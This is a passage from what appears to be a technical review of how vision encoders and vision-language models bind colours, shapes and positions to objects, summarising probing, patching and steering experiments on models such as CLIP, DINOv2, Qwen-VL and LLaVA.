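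Koishigarina and colleagues compare these scores with chance levels of 12% and 25%, which makes the evidence for binding look stronger than it is. A probe that could read both colours in a two-object scene, but not which object had which, would be right about half the time. As a better control, they also trained encoders to register which features were present without pairing them. Probes on these encoders' image vectors scored 66%, compared with 96% for CLIP on similar scenes, and only that 30-point difference indicates binding.

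An untrained encoder is another control, because even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in its input. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), probes scored 98% with CLIP and 90% with random weights on one set of scenes. That test used vectors rebuilt from averages over many pictures, which probably made it easier, so the 90% is not a baseline for the earlier result. Still, it shows that a high probe score alone doesn't prove a model has learned to bind.

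On a harder task, a search for a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, linear probes on CLIP's image vectors were right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. The untrained encoder did no better than chance. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model built on CLIP's image encoder, had done poorly at this kind of search in tests by Campbell and colleagues. The comparison favours the probes because Koishigarina and colleagues trained them for this search, while LLaVA-1.5 had to follow a written question. Crowding also made some pairings harder to read. The colour probes' accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

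Uselis and colleagues suggest why the pairing is in the image vector but does not help with captions. The vector for a scene with two objects is close to the sum of a vector for each object. They tested this by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's, such as that of a cube in a different colour. When they estimated each object's vector by averaging over many scenes that contained it, probes read the edited vectors correctly at least 94% of the time. When they instead used pictures of a single object, probes read CLIP's edited image vectors correctly 86% and 92% of the time on two sets of scenes. Each object's vector is in turn roughly a sum of feature vectors. A sum of feature vectors alone cannot hold the pairing, so the pairing must be in the part of each object's vector that the sum leaves out.

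They could not find a simple rule that predicts an object's vector from its features. CLIP seems to have learned many combinations separately, and its two encoders probably learned them differently, so the vectors for a picture of a blue cube and the words "blue cube" may not match. If this is right, translating between the two encoders should help. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied every caption vector by a single learned matrix and left CLIP itself unchanged. The share of correct choices rose from 58% to 95% on one set of generated scenes, but only from 63% to 69% on a test of attributes in photographs. The evidence that CLIP's vectors already encoded which attributes belonged to which object is therefore much stronger for simple scenes than for photographs.

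### Measuring binding in bits

Huang and colleagues measured how much of a crowded scene's pairing the vectors contain. They write the feature code *F* and the object code *O*, described earlier, as lists of ones and zeros that mark which features and which objects are present. They define the binding information in a model's vectors *Z* as

*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

*H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about which objects are in the scene before anyone looks at the vectors, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits. If all scenes are equally likely, each bit of information halves the number of scenes still possible.

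Their pictures showed 18 coloured shapes that did not overlap. Each picture used six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, which allows 36 combinations, and 18 of these appeared. There are 8,058,525,440 ways to choose the 18 so that every colour and shape occurs at least once. The test pictures used 131 different sets of colours and shapes, so

*H*(*O*) = log₂(131 × 8,058,525,440) = 39.9 bits

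Of these, log₂(131) = 7.0 bits concern which features are present, and the other 32.9 concern how they pair up.

Huang and colleagues estimated the remaining uncertainty by training probes to give a probability for each possible object. The probes' average cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, is at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, so subtracting it from 39.9 bits gives a minimum for the binding information. A better probe could raise that minimum. The table shows the results for DINOv2-Large, a vision encoder that Meta trained on pictures without captions.

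| Vectors | Probe | Uncertainty left (bits) | Binding information (bits) | Share of the 39.9 bits | Share after removing feature information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 34.2 | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 22.0 | 17.9 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 20.6 | 19.4 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention | 3.1 | 36.8 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

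Before probing, about a trillion scenes are possible. The best probe on the summary token reduces the uncertainty to that of a choice among 1.6 million scenes, while the probe on the patch tokens reduces it to that of a choice among about nine.

The last column is there because some of what a vector reveals about objects follows from the features alone. If nothing in the picture is red, there can be no red square. To remove this part, Huang and colleagues subtract the feature information:

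*I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = *I*(*O*; *Z*) − *I*(*F*; *Z*)

The linear probe found 5.7 − 5.4 = 0.3 bits of binding information out of 32.9, or 0.8% using unrounded values. This slightly understates its result, because the 5.4 bits of feature information come from a quadratic probe. A linear probe found only 2.6 bits of feature information, and subtracting that instead leaves 3.1 bits, or about 9%, still far less than the quadratic probe found.

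The gap between the two kinds of probe gives evidence about how the vector stores binding. A linear probe adds up weighted numbers from the vector. If the vector mainly lists features, the probe can add the evidence for "red" to the evidence for "square", but a scene with a red circle and a blue square would produce the same total as one with a red square and a blue circle. A quadratic probe also multiplies pairs of numbers, so it can respond to "red" and "square" in combination. Huang and colleagues then made the quadratic probes for all red objects share one set of weights, and did the same for every other colour and shape. The information the probes recovered fell only from 17.9 to 15.5 bits. Most of the binding they could read from the summary token therefore has a reusable structure, much like the product code described earlier.

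Differences in setup may explain why this seems to conflict with the success of linear probes on CLIP. Those probes were mostly applied to scenes with two objects, while these pictures had 18, and linear probes on CLIP also did much worse when there were many objects. The encoders and the questions differed as well.

The attention probe is the most relevant one for vision-language models because it works much like the attention layers of a language backbone. For each possible object, it learned to score every patch, then took an average of the patches weighted by those scores. When the object was in the picture, the highest weight almost always fell on a patch that showed it. A backbone that receives such patches could in principle select the right one as well.

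For each possible object, the probes received the correct answers for all the objects earlier in the list, which a model naming the colour of one cup is not given. Without those answers, the quadratic probe on the summary token recovered 12.6 bits instead of 17.9.

More realistic scenes gave lower figures, but the measurement was also different. Huang and colleagues rendered three-dimensional objects from five camera heights. After they removed feature information, the share of binding information was 58.7% from the highest camera and 45.0% from the lowest, where objects hid more of one another. On photographs with 20 common kinds of object and 20 colours, it was 41.8% for DINOv2 and 45.8% for CLIP. All of these tests used the summary token together with an average of the patch tokens. Averaging can blur a pairing that the separate patches still contain, so the lower figures don't show that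 the pairing is missing from the patches.

A version of CLIP that takes larger pictures (336 pixels on a side instead of 224) had more binding information for drawn shapes, 56.4% compared with 47.7%. For colours in photographs the gain was only 0.6 points, so low resolution is unlikely to be the main reason for the low figure on photographs.

The 92.2% result applies to one encoder and one kind of drawing, but Michalkiewicz and colleagues also got high accuracy by weighting individual patches. Together, these results are good evidence that patch vectors can keep the features of separate objects apart. It is still unknown whether they do so equally well for overlapping objects in photographs.

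### Which patches belong to one object

A bowl usually covers many patches, so a model also has to work out which patches belong to the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to judge whether two patches of a photograph show the same object. A probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

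| Encoder | Highest probe accuracy | Share of baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% |
| Trained on labelled photographs | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 14% |

All four models are large vision transformers, so the differences probably come from their training. MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images, which seems to require less information about whole objects.

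The signal was strongest about three quarters of the way through DINOv2-Large and two thirds of the way through CLIP. In a test picture with a red boat and three red cars, two of them identical, the middle layers of DINOv2-Large distinguished the cars, but later layers increasingly grouped them together. This is a single picture, but the pattern could affect answers to questions about similar objects. If a vision-language model takes its image tokens from a late layer, those tokens may make it harder to tell one red car from the next.

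A larger follow-up, Singal's *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026), supports part of this. It found that probes mistook two objects for one about 12 to 13 points more often when the objects belonged to the same class. The gap was about the same after Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size. A simple measure of similarity between the two patch vectors produced a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so visual similarity does not seem to explain all of the probes' gap. Among small objects in COCO photographs, the probes' gap was 27.8 points.

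The signal also faded with distance. For large objects in DINOv3, a newer encoder, the probe's average probability that two patches of one object belonged together fell from 0.74 when they were less than three patches apart to 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. The decline roughly follows

*P*(same | *d*) = *a* *e*^(−*d*/*λ*) + *c*

Here *d* is the distance in patches, *λ* sets how quickly the signal fades, and *c* is the level at which it stops falling. For CLIP, *λ* was about 7.6, so the distance-dependent part of the signal fell by nearly two thirds over eight patches. Singal points out that some fading is expected because nearby patches look alike. More surprisingly, the signal that remains at long range seems to follow the object's class, so it would link two different cups.

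Singal found no effect of occlusion after controlling for object size, but Huang and colleagues found less binding information when objects hid one another. Both results can be right, because Singal tested whether pairs of patches in photographs belong together, while Huang and colleagues tested whether averaged vectors pair the right features in generated scenes.

Weak separation of similar objects would be consistent with the misbindings in InstaBind-Lite, whose groups consist of objects of the same kind, but nobody has shown that it causes them. Li and colleagues found that the encoder makes some use of the grouping signal. When they shuffled the signal among the patches at one layer and retrained a system that outlines individual objects, the average overlap between its outlines and the correct ones fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. But outlining a cup is a different task from answering a question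 about its colour, and they did not test a vision-language model.

### When a model does not use what a probe can read

A vision-language model can do much worse than its vision encoder allows. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with direct readouts of their vision encoders on six visual tasks, such as judging depth and finding the same point in another picture. The readouts solved the tasks well, but the complete models often did little better than guessing.

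Fu and colleagues found that probes did about as well at every layer of the backbone as on the encoder's output, which suggests that the backbone does not degrade the visual information. Adding up to ten learned vectors to the prompt brought only small gains, so the wording of the question was probably not the main problem. Retraining the backbone improved the answers more than retraining the encoder or the connector. Fu and colleagues conclude that the backbone makes poor use of the visual information available to it. This conclusion may not apply to swapped colours, because judging depth is not a binding task.

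In a closer test, *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour, material or shape of an object in photographs averaging more than 17 objects. The main probe takes the image tokens inside the target's outline or bounding box, converts each into a ranking of words, and checks whether the correct word ranks above the alternatives. A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself.

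The probes found evidence of both the object and the correct feature in 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated lower limits of 77.5% and 61.0%. These limits depend on an assumption about how the probes respond when noise covers the object.

In both models the image tokens come before the question, so they cannot depend on which object the question is about. The model must select the right tokens afterwards, and could make a binding error in doing so. The probes skip this step because the researchers supply the object's location. The 84.4% and 70.0% therefore cannot be read as misbinding rates, since they include cases in which the model followed a language prior or misunderstood the question, as well as cases in which it used a neighbouring object's colour. Checking whether each wrong answer matched another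 object in the photograph would help distinguish these cases.

Veikherman and colleagues also increased the attention from the text to the target's image tokens. This corrected 25.2% of the errors for which the probes had found evidence of the right feature, and 12% of the others. Directing a model to the right place therefore helps more when the right feature is available there. About three quarters of the first group of errors remained, so either the added attention was too crude or selecting the right place was not the only problem.

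Some evidence that models leave visual information unused has little bearing on binding. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which changing the picture had almost no effect on the answer of one model, Qwen3-VL. Probes on the encoders of six models distinguished the changed pictures from the originals 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' answers changed far less often. But detecting that a picture has changed is easier than reading the fact the question asks for. The researchers also chose the cases because Qwen3-VL's answer hardly changed, which makes a large gap between the probes' accuracy and the rate of changed answers more likely.

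*VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models match things better when the things have names, although probes find enough information to match them in both cases. Teaching a model made-up names for new shapes removed much of the difference. A model may therefore use visual information more readily when it can put that information into words. This could explain why models have trouble with odd shapes, but not why a model calls a red cup blue, since "red", "blue" and "cup" are all common words.

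Location may be harder for the backbone to read than other features. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), linear probes recovered the coordinates of chart objects more accurately from the vision encoders of three models than from their language layers. This differs from what Fu and colleagues found on their tasks. The drop in accuracy would fit the idea that models read features from slightly wrong places, but linear probes may again be less accurate only because the format has changed.

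Probes can also make a model look worse than it is. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, limited how much information the image vectors of three CLIP-based models could take in from surrounding parts of the image, and the language backbone largely compensated. A model can therefore still use a pairing that is hard to read from its encoder, and it may fail to use one that is easy to read. Researchers have to change the signals and check whether the answer changes to find out which ones a model relies on.

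## What happens when binding signals inside the model are changed

The most common way to change a model's internal signals is patching, which replaces an internal vector with one from another run of the same model.

### How patching works

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used patching to study how text-only models keep track of who lives where. Suppose a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Asked where Alice lives, it answers "Paris". The researchers then run the model on a second text, which places Carol in Italy and Dave in Japan. They replace the vectors at "France" in the first run with those at "Italy" from the second, and leave everything else unchanged. Asked about Alice again, the model answers "Rome".

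The new answer shows that the vectors at that word carry the identity of the country. They must also carry something that links the country to a person, because the copied vectors come from a text that never mentions Alice. The link could be the word's position in the text, since "Italy" now stands where "France" did. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing the model's position signals so that it processed the two countries as if they had swapped positions. The answers hardly changed, so the link had to be something else in the vectors.

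### Binding IDs in text models

Feng and Steinhardt call this link a binding ID. They propose that the model adds it to the vector for the content:

vector for the country in pair *k* = *f*(country) + *b*(*k*)

Here *f* depends only on the country, and the ID *b* depends only on which pair the country belongs to. Each name has an ID that matches its country's. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the country whose ID matches hers.

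If this is right, swapping the IDs should swap the answers. Researchers can't observe *b* directly, but they can estimate the difference between two IDs by averaging the vectors for many countries in the second pair and subtracting the average for many countries in the first pair. The subtraction cancels out the countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, then added it to the first country's vectors and subtracted it from the second's. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the original answer.

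| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Same size of change in random directions | 97–98% | 100% |

After a single swap, the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, a binding error that the researchers caused on purpose. The double swap is the most convincing result because it restored the correct answers. A further change would not have done that if the changes had merely damaged the vectors.

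Feng and Steinhardt also replaced the two pairs' IDs with ones they chose. A smaller LLaMA model answered well when the two IDs were far apart, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, when they were close together. In text, similar IDs are therefore enough to cause mix-ups, even when the names and countries remain distinct.

Only sufficiently large models showed this mechanism, and one question-answering task worked differently. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models and reported that retrieval by position works well for items at the beginning and end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where two other mechanisms give sharper signals. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that turning a language model into a vision-language model made its binding less dependent on position and more symbolic, though the exact strategy varied with the vision encoder and the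 random starting weights. Results from text models are therefore only a rough guide to binding in images.

### Linking an object in a picture to a label

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, repeated the ID swap with pictures of two three-dimensional objects. A picture might show a green sphere and a red cube, with text saying that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. The model is then asked what the sphere contains. The text never mentions a sphere, so the model has to use the picture to link "sphere" to "green object".

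LLaVA-OneVision-7B always answered correctly before Saravanan and colleagues changed its binding IDs. When they swapped the estimated IDs on the image tokens, its accuracy fell to 0% for one object and 5% for the other. Swapping the IDs on the items instead had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to 100% and 95%. Random changes of the same size had no effect. The researchers had estimated the IDs from different shapes, colours and letters, so the signal does not depend on particular objects.

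This experiment covers only the link between an object in the picture and a label in the text. It did not make the model call the sphere red. It also tested only one model, with two objects, where a swap has only one possible outcome.

The swap worked best when it included three extra tokens on every side of the object. Each object covered 5×5 tokens in each of two crops of the picture, so the swap changed up to 11×11 tokens in each crop. About four fifths of the changed tokens showed background.

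### Three groups of attention heads

Assouel and colleagues studied binding within the picture itself by having models complete a description. For a picture of a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, the text "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a" should continue with "green triangle". The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible. Each attention layer of a transformer has several heads working in parallel, and each head copies information from the tokens it selects.

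They found three groups of heads, which they describe as passing along a position ID, a signal that marks an object by its place in the scene, whatever the object is. The layers in the table are for Qwen2-VL.

| Group | What the heads do | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | Find the position of each object that the text mentions | 12–16 |
| ID selection | Work out the position of the object to describe next | 18–19 |
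| Feature retrieval | Fetch the colour and shape from that position | 20–27 |

To find the selection heads, Assouel and colleagues used a form of patching that separates position from colour. Suppose a picture has an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, and the text reads "There is an orange triangle and a". The answer is "purple". A second picture swaps the triangles, so the answer is still "purple", but the purple triangle is now on the left. The researchers copied one head's output at the last word from the run on the second picture into the run on the first. The answer should stay "purple" if the head carries the colour, but change to "orange" if it carries the position, because the orange triangle is on the left in the first picture.

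They scored each head by how far the patch moved the model towards the predicted answer:

*s* = (*M*\*[orange] − *M*\*[purple]) − (*M*[orange] − *M*[purple])

*M* is the raw score the model gives each word before converting scores into probabilities, and the asterisk marks the patched run. If the scores for orange and purple are 2 and 9 before the patch and 5 and 8 after it, *s* is (5 − 8) − (2 − 9) = 4. The model would still answer "purple", so a head can have a clearly positive *s* even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

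The other two groups needed slightly different patches. For the retrieval heads, the researchers patched the words describing the orange triangle instead of the last word. For the feature heads, they used a second picture in which the remaining triangle was in the same place but had a different colour, and the model then reported the new colour. An earlier version of the paper by Assouel and colleagues also reported that the heads that select a position attended mostly to the description of the previous object, which would help the model avoid naming it again. The feature heads attended mostly to the image tokens of the next object.

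### Sending the model to the wrong object

Having found the heads, Assouel and colleagues changed the position IDs directly, in computer-generated pictures that look like photographs. Each picture showed two animals of different colours against a background such as a beach or a museum. The researchers estimated the ID for "left" by averaging a head's output over many pictures, did the same for "right", and replaced one with the other:

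*õ* = *o* + *α*(*d*_target − *d*_original)

Here *o* is the head's normal output, *d* is the average output for a position, and *α* sets the strength of the change. After the text "There is a red dolphin and a", a successful swap makes the model describe the red dolphin again instead of the other animal.

The swap succeeded more than 79% of the time for each of the three groups of heads in all seven models, which came from the Qwen and LLaVA families. These are best-case figures, since the researchers tried many strengths and numbers of heads and reported the combination that worked best. Each picture also had only two animals, so there was only one wrong position to send the model to.

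In another test, the models had to name the colour of an object with a given shape, which is closer to an ordinary question. An attention head weights each image token by comparing a query from the current word with a key from that token. Assouel and colleagues swapped the position IDs in the keys of two objects, and the models then gave the colour of the wrong object. In the earlier version of the paper, the swap had this effect on Qwen2-VL 93% to 99% of the time when it covered layers 21 to 28, where most of the feature heads are, and much less often in earlier layers.

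That result shows that a binding error can occur when every colour and shape is intact, because the researchers changed only the signal that determines where the model reads those features. The result also supports the idea, suggested by the errors about circled letters, that models can take a real feature from the wrong place.

Position IDs may also play a part in counting. When Assouel and colleagues switched off the 250 highest-scoring of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 2,560 attention heads, the model's accuracy on a counting task fell to 0%. Switching off the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it near 70%. This is weak evidence that counting depends on binding, because the prompt asked the model to list the objects before giving the total. A model that can't find or describe objects will fail at listing them, whatever causes its usual counting errors.

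### Whether weak position IDs cause ordinary errors

Forcing a model to make a mistake does not prove that its ordinary mistakes arise the same way. Assouel and colleagues first looked for a connection by comparing scenes with high and low feature entropy. Objects in the high-entropy scenes had distinct colours and shapes, while the low-entropy scenes used every combination of a few colours and shapes, such as two of each for four objects. In the low-entropy scenes, the models' internal vectors reflected the objects' positions less clearly, and the models made more errors. This correlation does not show that the weaker position signal caused the errors, since shared features could have caused both separately.

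To test causation, the researchers tried to repair the model's position signals. For each grid position, they averaged the output of the selection heads over correct answers in high-entropy scenes. They then inserted these clean signals while the model processed low-entropy scenes. The last column of the table gives the improvement as a share of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of scene.

| Model | High entropy | Low entropy | Low entropy, repaired | Share of gap closed |
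|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Assouel and colleagues conclude that failures of the position IDs are responsible for binding errors. Their results support a weaker claim, that a poor position signal causes some of the errors in these scenes, because at least half of the gap remained in every model after the repair. The remaining gap could come from other stages, such as fetching the features. The repair could also have been too crude, since an average signal may not suit every picture.

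If the researchers inserted the signal for the target's true position, as the method implies, the repair also gave the model the target's location. An improvement shows that the model could use this information and had not computed it well enough on its own. It doesn't show whether the original failure was in the selection heads or in an earlier step that supplied them with bad information.

The repaired answers also may not have been binding errors. For example, a scene might contain a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, with the first three already listed in the text. Every combination of these colours and shapes is in the scene, so a wrong answer that uses them must repeat a listed object. The model may have made a binding error by giving the blue circle another object's features, or it may have lost track of the list. A scene with some combinations missing would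 be a better test, because the model could then report an object that isn't there.

### Where the information about order comes from

Cui and colleagues asked where position signals originate. Most of their pictures showed three items in a row or column, and the models had to complete a sentence about, for example, the colour of the square to the left of the green one. At the last word, the models went through much the same steps as Assouel and colleagues found. Patching Qwen2-VL-7B up to layer 19 changed nothing. In layers 20 to 22, the patch transferred a position, so the model named the colour at that position in its own picture. From layer 23 on, the patch transferred the colour from the other picture.

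Next they trained probes to predict whether an image token belonged to the left, middle or right square. The probes were almost perfect on the squares. They also gave consistent answers for the blank background, in strips that ran through each square. For instance, they classified a blank token above the left square as "left".

To test whether the strips matter, Cui and colleagues used a second picture with the colours in mirrored order. They replaced the left strip of the first picture with the right strip of the second, and the right strip with the left. Each colour stayed where it was, but its tokens now carried the position signal of the opposite side. When asked for the square on the left, Qwen2-VL-7B named the colour on the right. The swap had this effect even when they made it where the vision encoder's output enters the backbone, so the signal must come from the encoder. Swapping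 only the tokens of the squares, without the surrounding background, did not reliably change the answer.

The researchers then removed the order information by replacing each square's vectors with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's vectors with those of an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for squares, 62% for shapes and 43% for pictures of everyday objects, where guessing would give 33%. In this condition, patching only the squares did change the answer, in layers 11 to 20. The backbone had apparently built its own order signal on the object tokens, presumably from their positions in the token sequence. Cui and colleagues regard this signal as a backup.

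The backup works less well in some cases. With the encoder's information removed, Qwen2-VL-2B was right only 19% of the time about everyday objects, worse than guessing. Pixtral-12B seems to rely almost entirely on its backbone even in normal use. It was right only about 55% of the time about squares before any change, and removing the encoder's order information did not consistently lower its accuracy.

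### Object tokens or strips of background

These results seem to conflict with the key-swap result of Assouel and colleagues, who changed only the objects' tokens and still redirected the model. They attribute this to position IDs in the image tokens that each object covers.

The two experiments differed in what they changed and in the questions they asked. Assouel and colleagues altered the keys in the layers where the model fetches features, at twice the strength of an exact swap. Cui and colleagues replaced whole vectors with unexaggerated ones from a real picture, and the surrounding background still had the original order. To find the colour of the triangle, a model has to match a shape and read the colour there, but to find the object to the left of the green square, it has to compare positions, and the background may help with that.

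The object tokens may therefore contain a position signal that guides the final reading, while the background tokens contain copies of much the same information. Changing the object tokens alone would then work only if the change were strong and late enough to outweigh the copies. This would also explain why Saravanan and colleagues got the best results when they included a border of background tokens. Nobody has tested this explanation by making both kinds of change in one model with the same question.

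The strips arise because all patches in a column have the same horizontal coordinate, so a probe that learns to recognise "left" from a square will also recognise it elsewhere in the column. In Gemma-3-4B, where the encoder adds a fixed position vector to every patch at the start, the strips were present before the first attention layer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which handles position only inside its attention layers, they developed over the first five to ten layers.

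The models also use an object's relative position, not just its coordinates. Cui and colleagues put a square in the same place in two pictures, as the rightmost of three in one and the leftmost in the other, and probes could still distinguish the two cases. Patching suggested that the encoder supplies both absolute position and order within the group, while the backbone's own signal encodes almost only order. Assouel and colleagues likewise found that Qwen models mainly mark an object's place relative to the others, though this pattern was less clear in the LLaVA models.

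### Errors about left, right, above and below

A model that puts a dog on the wrong side of a newspaper may have made a binding error. Cui and colleagues tested models with questions about COCO photographs, such as whether the dog was to the left or right of the newspaper. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would give 25%. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 60% and Gemma-3-4B scored 53%.

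They then tried to correct the failures by strengthening the order signal. For each image token, they added the directions that their position probes had learned:

new vector = old vector + *α* × probe direction

The strength *α* ranged from 1 to 15. The control added random directions instead. The table shows the share of failures that each method corrected.

| How the researchers chose the strength | Qwen2-VL-2B, order signal | Qwen2-VL-2B, random | Gemma-3-4B, order signal | Gemma-3-4B, random |
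|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best strength for each question | 54.5% | 13.1% | 40.2% | 9.6% |
| One strength for all questions | 42.6% | 13.1% | 26.8% | 7.7% |

The figures in the top row are upper limits, since nobody can choose the best strength for each question without knowing the answer. The bottom row uses a single strength, but it was also the one that worked best on the same failures. When the researchers chose the strength using some of the failures and tested it on the rest, the order signal corrected 18 of 52 for Qwen2-VL-2B (35%) and random directions corrected 9 (17%). The order signal still corrected twice as many failures as random directions, rather than four times as many.

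A correction rate also leaves out the right answers that the change makes wrong. Cui and colleagues ran all 440 questions again at a strength of 6. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the change corrected 36.9% of the failures and made 6.4% of the right answers wrong, so accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%. For Gemma-3-4B, it corrected 22.6% and made 18.5% wrong, so accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%. On seven tests unrelated to location, the largest loss at this strength was 5 points.

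The experiment is good evidence that the order signal affects these answers, at least in Qwen2-VL-2B. It is less clear how the change works inside the model. As written, the formula adds the same vector to every image token, so it does not increase the difference between tokens on the left and tokens on the right. The addition may cause later layers to make more use of order information that was already there.

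Some results suggest that the signal is quite general. Directions learned from left and right corrected 33% of Qwen2-VL-2B's failures about above and below, nearly as many as directions learned from above and below (35%), while random directions corrected 2%. The model may use the same code for "first" and "second" in both cases. Amplifying the signal also corrected most of the model's failures about whether one object was in front of or behind another.

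It is harder to say how many of the failures were binding errors. There are only two options, so a wrong guess looks the same as a swap. A model that always prefers the first option would also fail every question under the strict scoring, without misjudging any position.

When Gemma-3-4B had to reason step by step, its text sometimes showed where an error came from. In one case it wrote that the giraffe was clearly above the bird and then answered "above", although the question was about the bird. It had the positions right but gave the answer for the wrong animal. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemma's overall accuracy to 46% and raised Qwen2-VL-2B's to 75%.

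Larger and newer models rarely fail this test. Qwen2-VL-7B was right 96% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99% of the time, with six failures. The amplification results therefore mostly apply to errors that small models make but slightly larger ones rarely make.

### Concept vectors and steering

Position IDs concern where a feature belongs. Savietto and colleagues studied the features themselves by looking for "concept vectors", which are directions in the model's vectors that stand for concepts such as "red" or "blue square". Their most reliable way to find the vector for "red" is to average the image tokens that show a red shape, subtract the average of all tokens, and scale the result to length 1.

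To check that the model uses these directions, they changed one concept into another by steering. Every image token **h** becomes

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **v**_red) **v**_red + (**h** · **v**_red) **v**_blue

The product **h** · **v**_red measures how much "red" the token contains. If it is 5, the formula removes 5 units of red and adds 5 units of blue. Tokens with no red stay as they are. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B called a red rose blue, but its description was otherwise normal.

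Savietto and colleagues tried this on 60 photographs, steering each of six colours towards every other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported the new colour 84.7% of the time, InternVL2.5-8B 88.4% and Gemma 3 12B 95.7%, although the vectors came from drawings with a single shade of each colour.

Vectors from trained probes did far worse, with a success rate of 3.7% for both Qwen and Gemma. A probe learns whatever separates red pictures from others, but the model may make little use of that information.

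The researchers also steered whole combinations in drawings with several objects. An attempt succeeded if the model stopped reporting the red square, started reporting a blue triangle, and did not change its report of a third object. Steering with the average-based vectors succeeded in 78.1% of cases for Qwen, 75.3% for Gemma and 35.9% for InternVL.

Steering provides causal evidence that concept vectors influence what a model reports, but it doesn't show what causes binding errors. Steering a model to describe a red rose as blue introduces a colour that may not be in the picture, so the result is more like an unsupported answer than a swap of colours between two objects.

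### Overlap between concept vectors

The link to binding errors comes from a separate analysis. Savietto and colleagues compared the concept vectors of different objects and found that the vectors are more similar when the objects share a colour or a shape. They then asked the models whether a picture of 2 to 40 coloured shapes contained a given combination, such as a purple heart, and grouped the pictures by the similarity between the target's vector and that of the most similar distractor.

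Accuracy fell as similarity rose, with correlations across the groups ranging from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. The models missed purple hearts that were there and reported purple hearts in pictures that had only other purple shapes and hearts of other colors. These errors are expected if overlapping vectors interfere with each other.

The correlations make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they compare averages over groups of pictures, which hides most of the variation between individual pictures. The similarity of the closest distractor can also reflect other factors, such as the number of objects, since a crowded picture is more likely to contain something similar to the target. With six colours and six shapes, a distractor chosen at random shares a feature with the target 29% of the time, but the chance that at least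 one of ten does is about 97%. Crowding can cause errors even when the vectors don't overlap.

Even with the number of objects held constant, the analysis could not separate the effect of similar vectors from the effect of similar features, because a purple star resembles a purple heart both in the picture and inside the model. To show that overlap between vectors causes errors, researchers would have to make two concept vectors more similar without changing the picture, then check whether the model mixes up the two objects more often. Feng and Steinhardt did something like this for binding IDs in text, but Savietto and colleagues did not do it for concept vectors.

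In their other test, Savietto and colleagues showed a model 4 to 12 coloured squares labelled with letters and had it pick the one closest to a colour in a second picture. They measured confidence as the raw score of the chosen letter minus the average score of the other letters. They compared this with how far the chosen colour stood out from the rest, measured either by hue or by the similarity of concept vectors.

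| | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with confidence, by hue | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with confidence, by concept vectors | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Correct predictions of the model's choice, by hue | 72.3% | 71.6% | 67.1% |
| Correct predictions of the model's choice, by concept vectors | 74.6% | 70.9% | 69.6% |

Both measures predicted the models' choices about equally well, but the concept vectors were clearly better at predicting their confidence. When several colours had similar vectors, the models' scores for the letters were closer together. This is again a correlation, and comparing shades is not a binding task. If overlap between vectors also causes binding errors, some of those errors may come with a lower answer probability, even when the wording of the answer doesn't reflect this.

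## Other explanations of the same wrong answers

A model that calls a blue bowl red may have taken the colour from a red cup next to it, but other faults can produce the same answer. The language prior may have overridden the image, or the vision encoder may not have resolved the detail. The model may also have had the right evidence but answered wrongly because of a decision bias, such as a tendency to answer "yes". Each of these faults can occur even when the picture contains only one object, so the model has no second object to take features from.

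### Counts that follow the usual number

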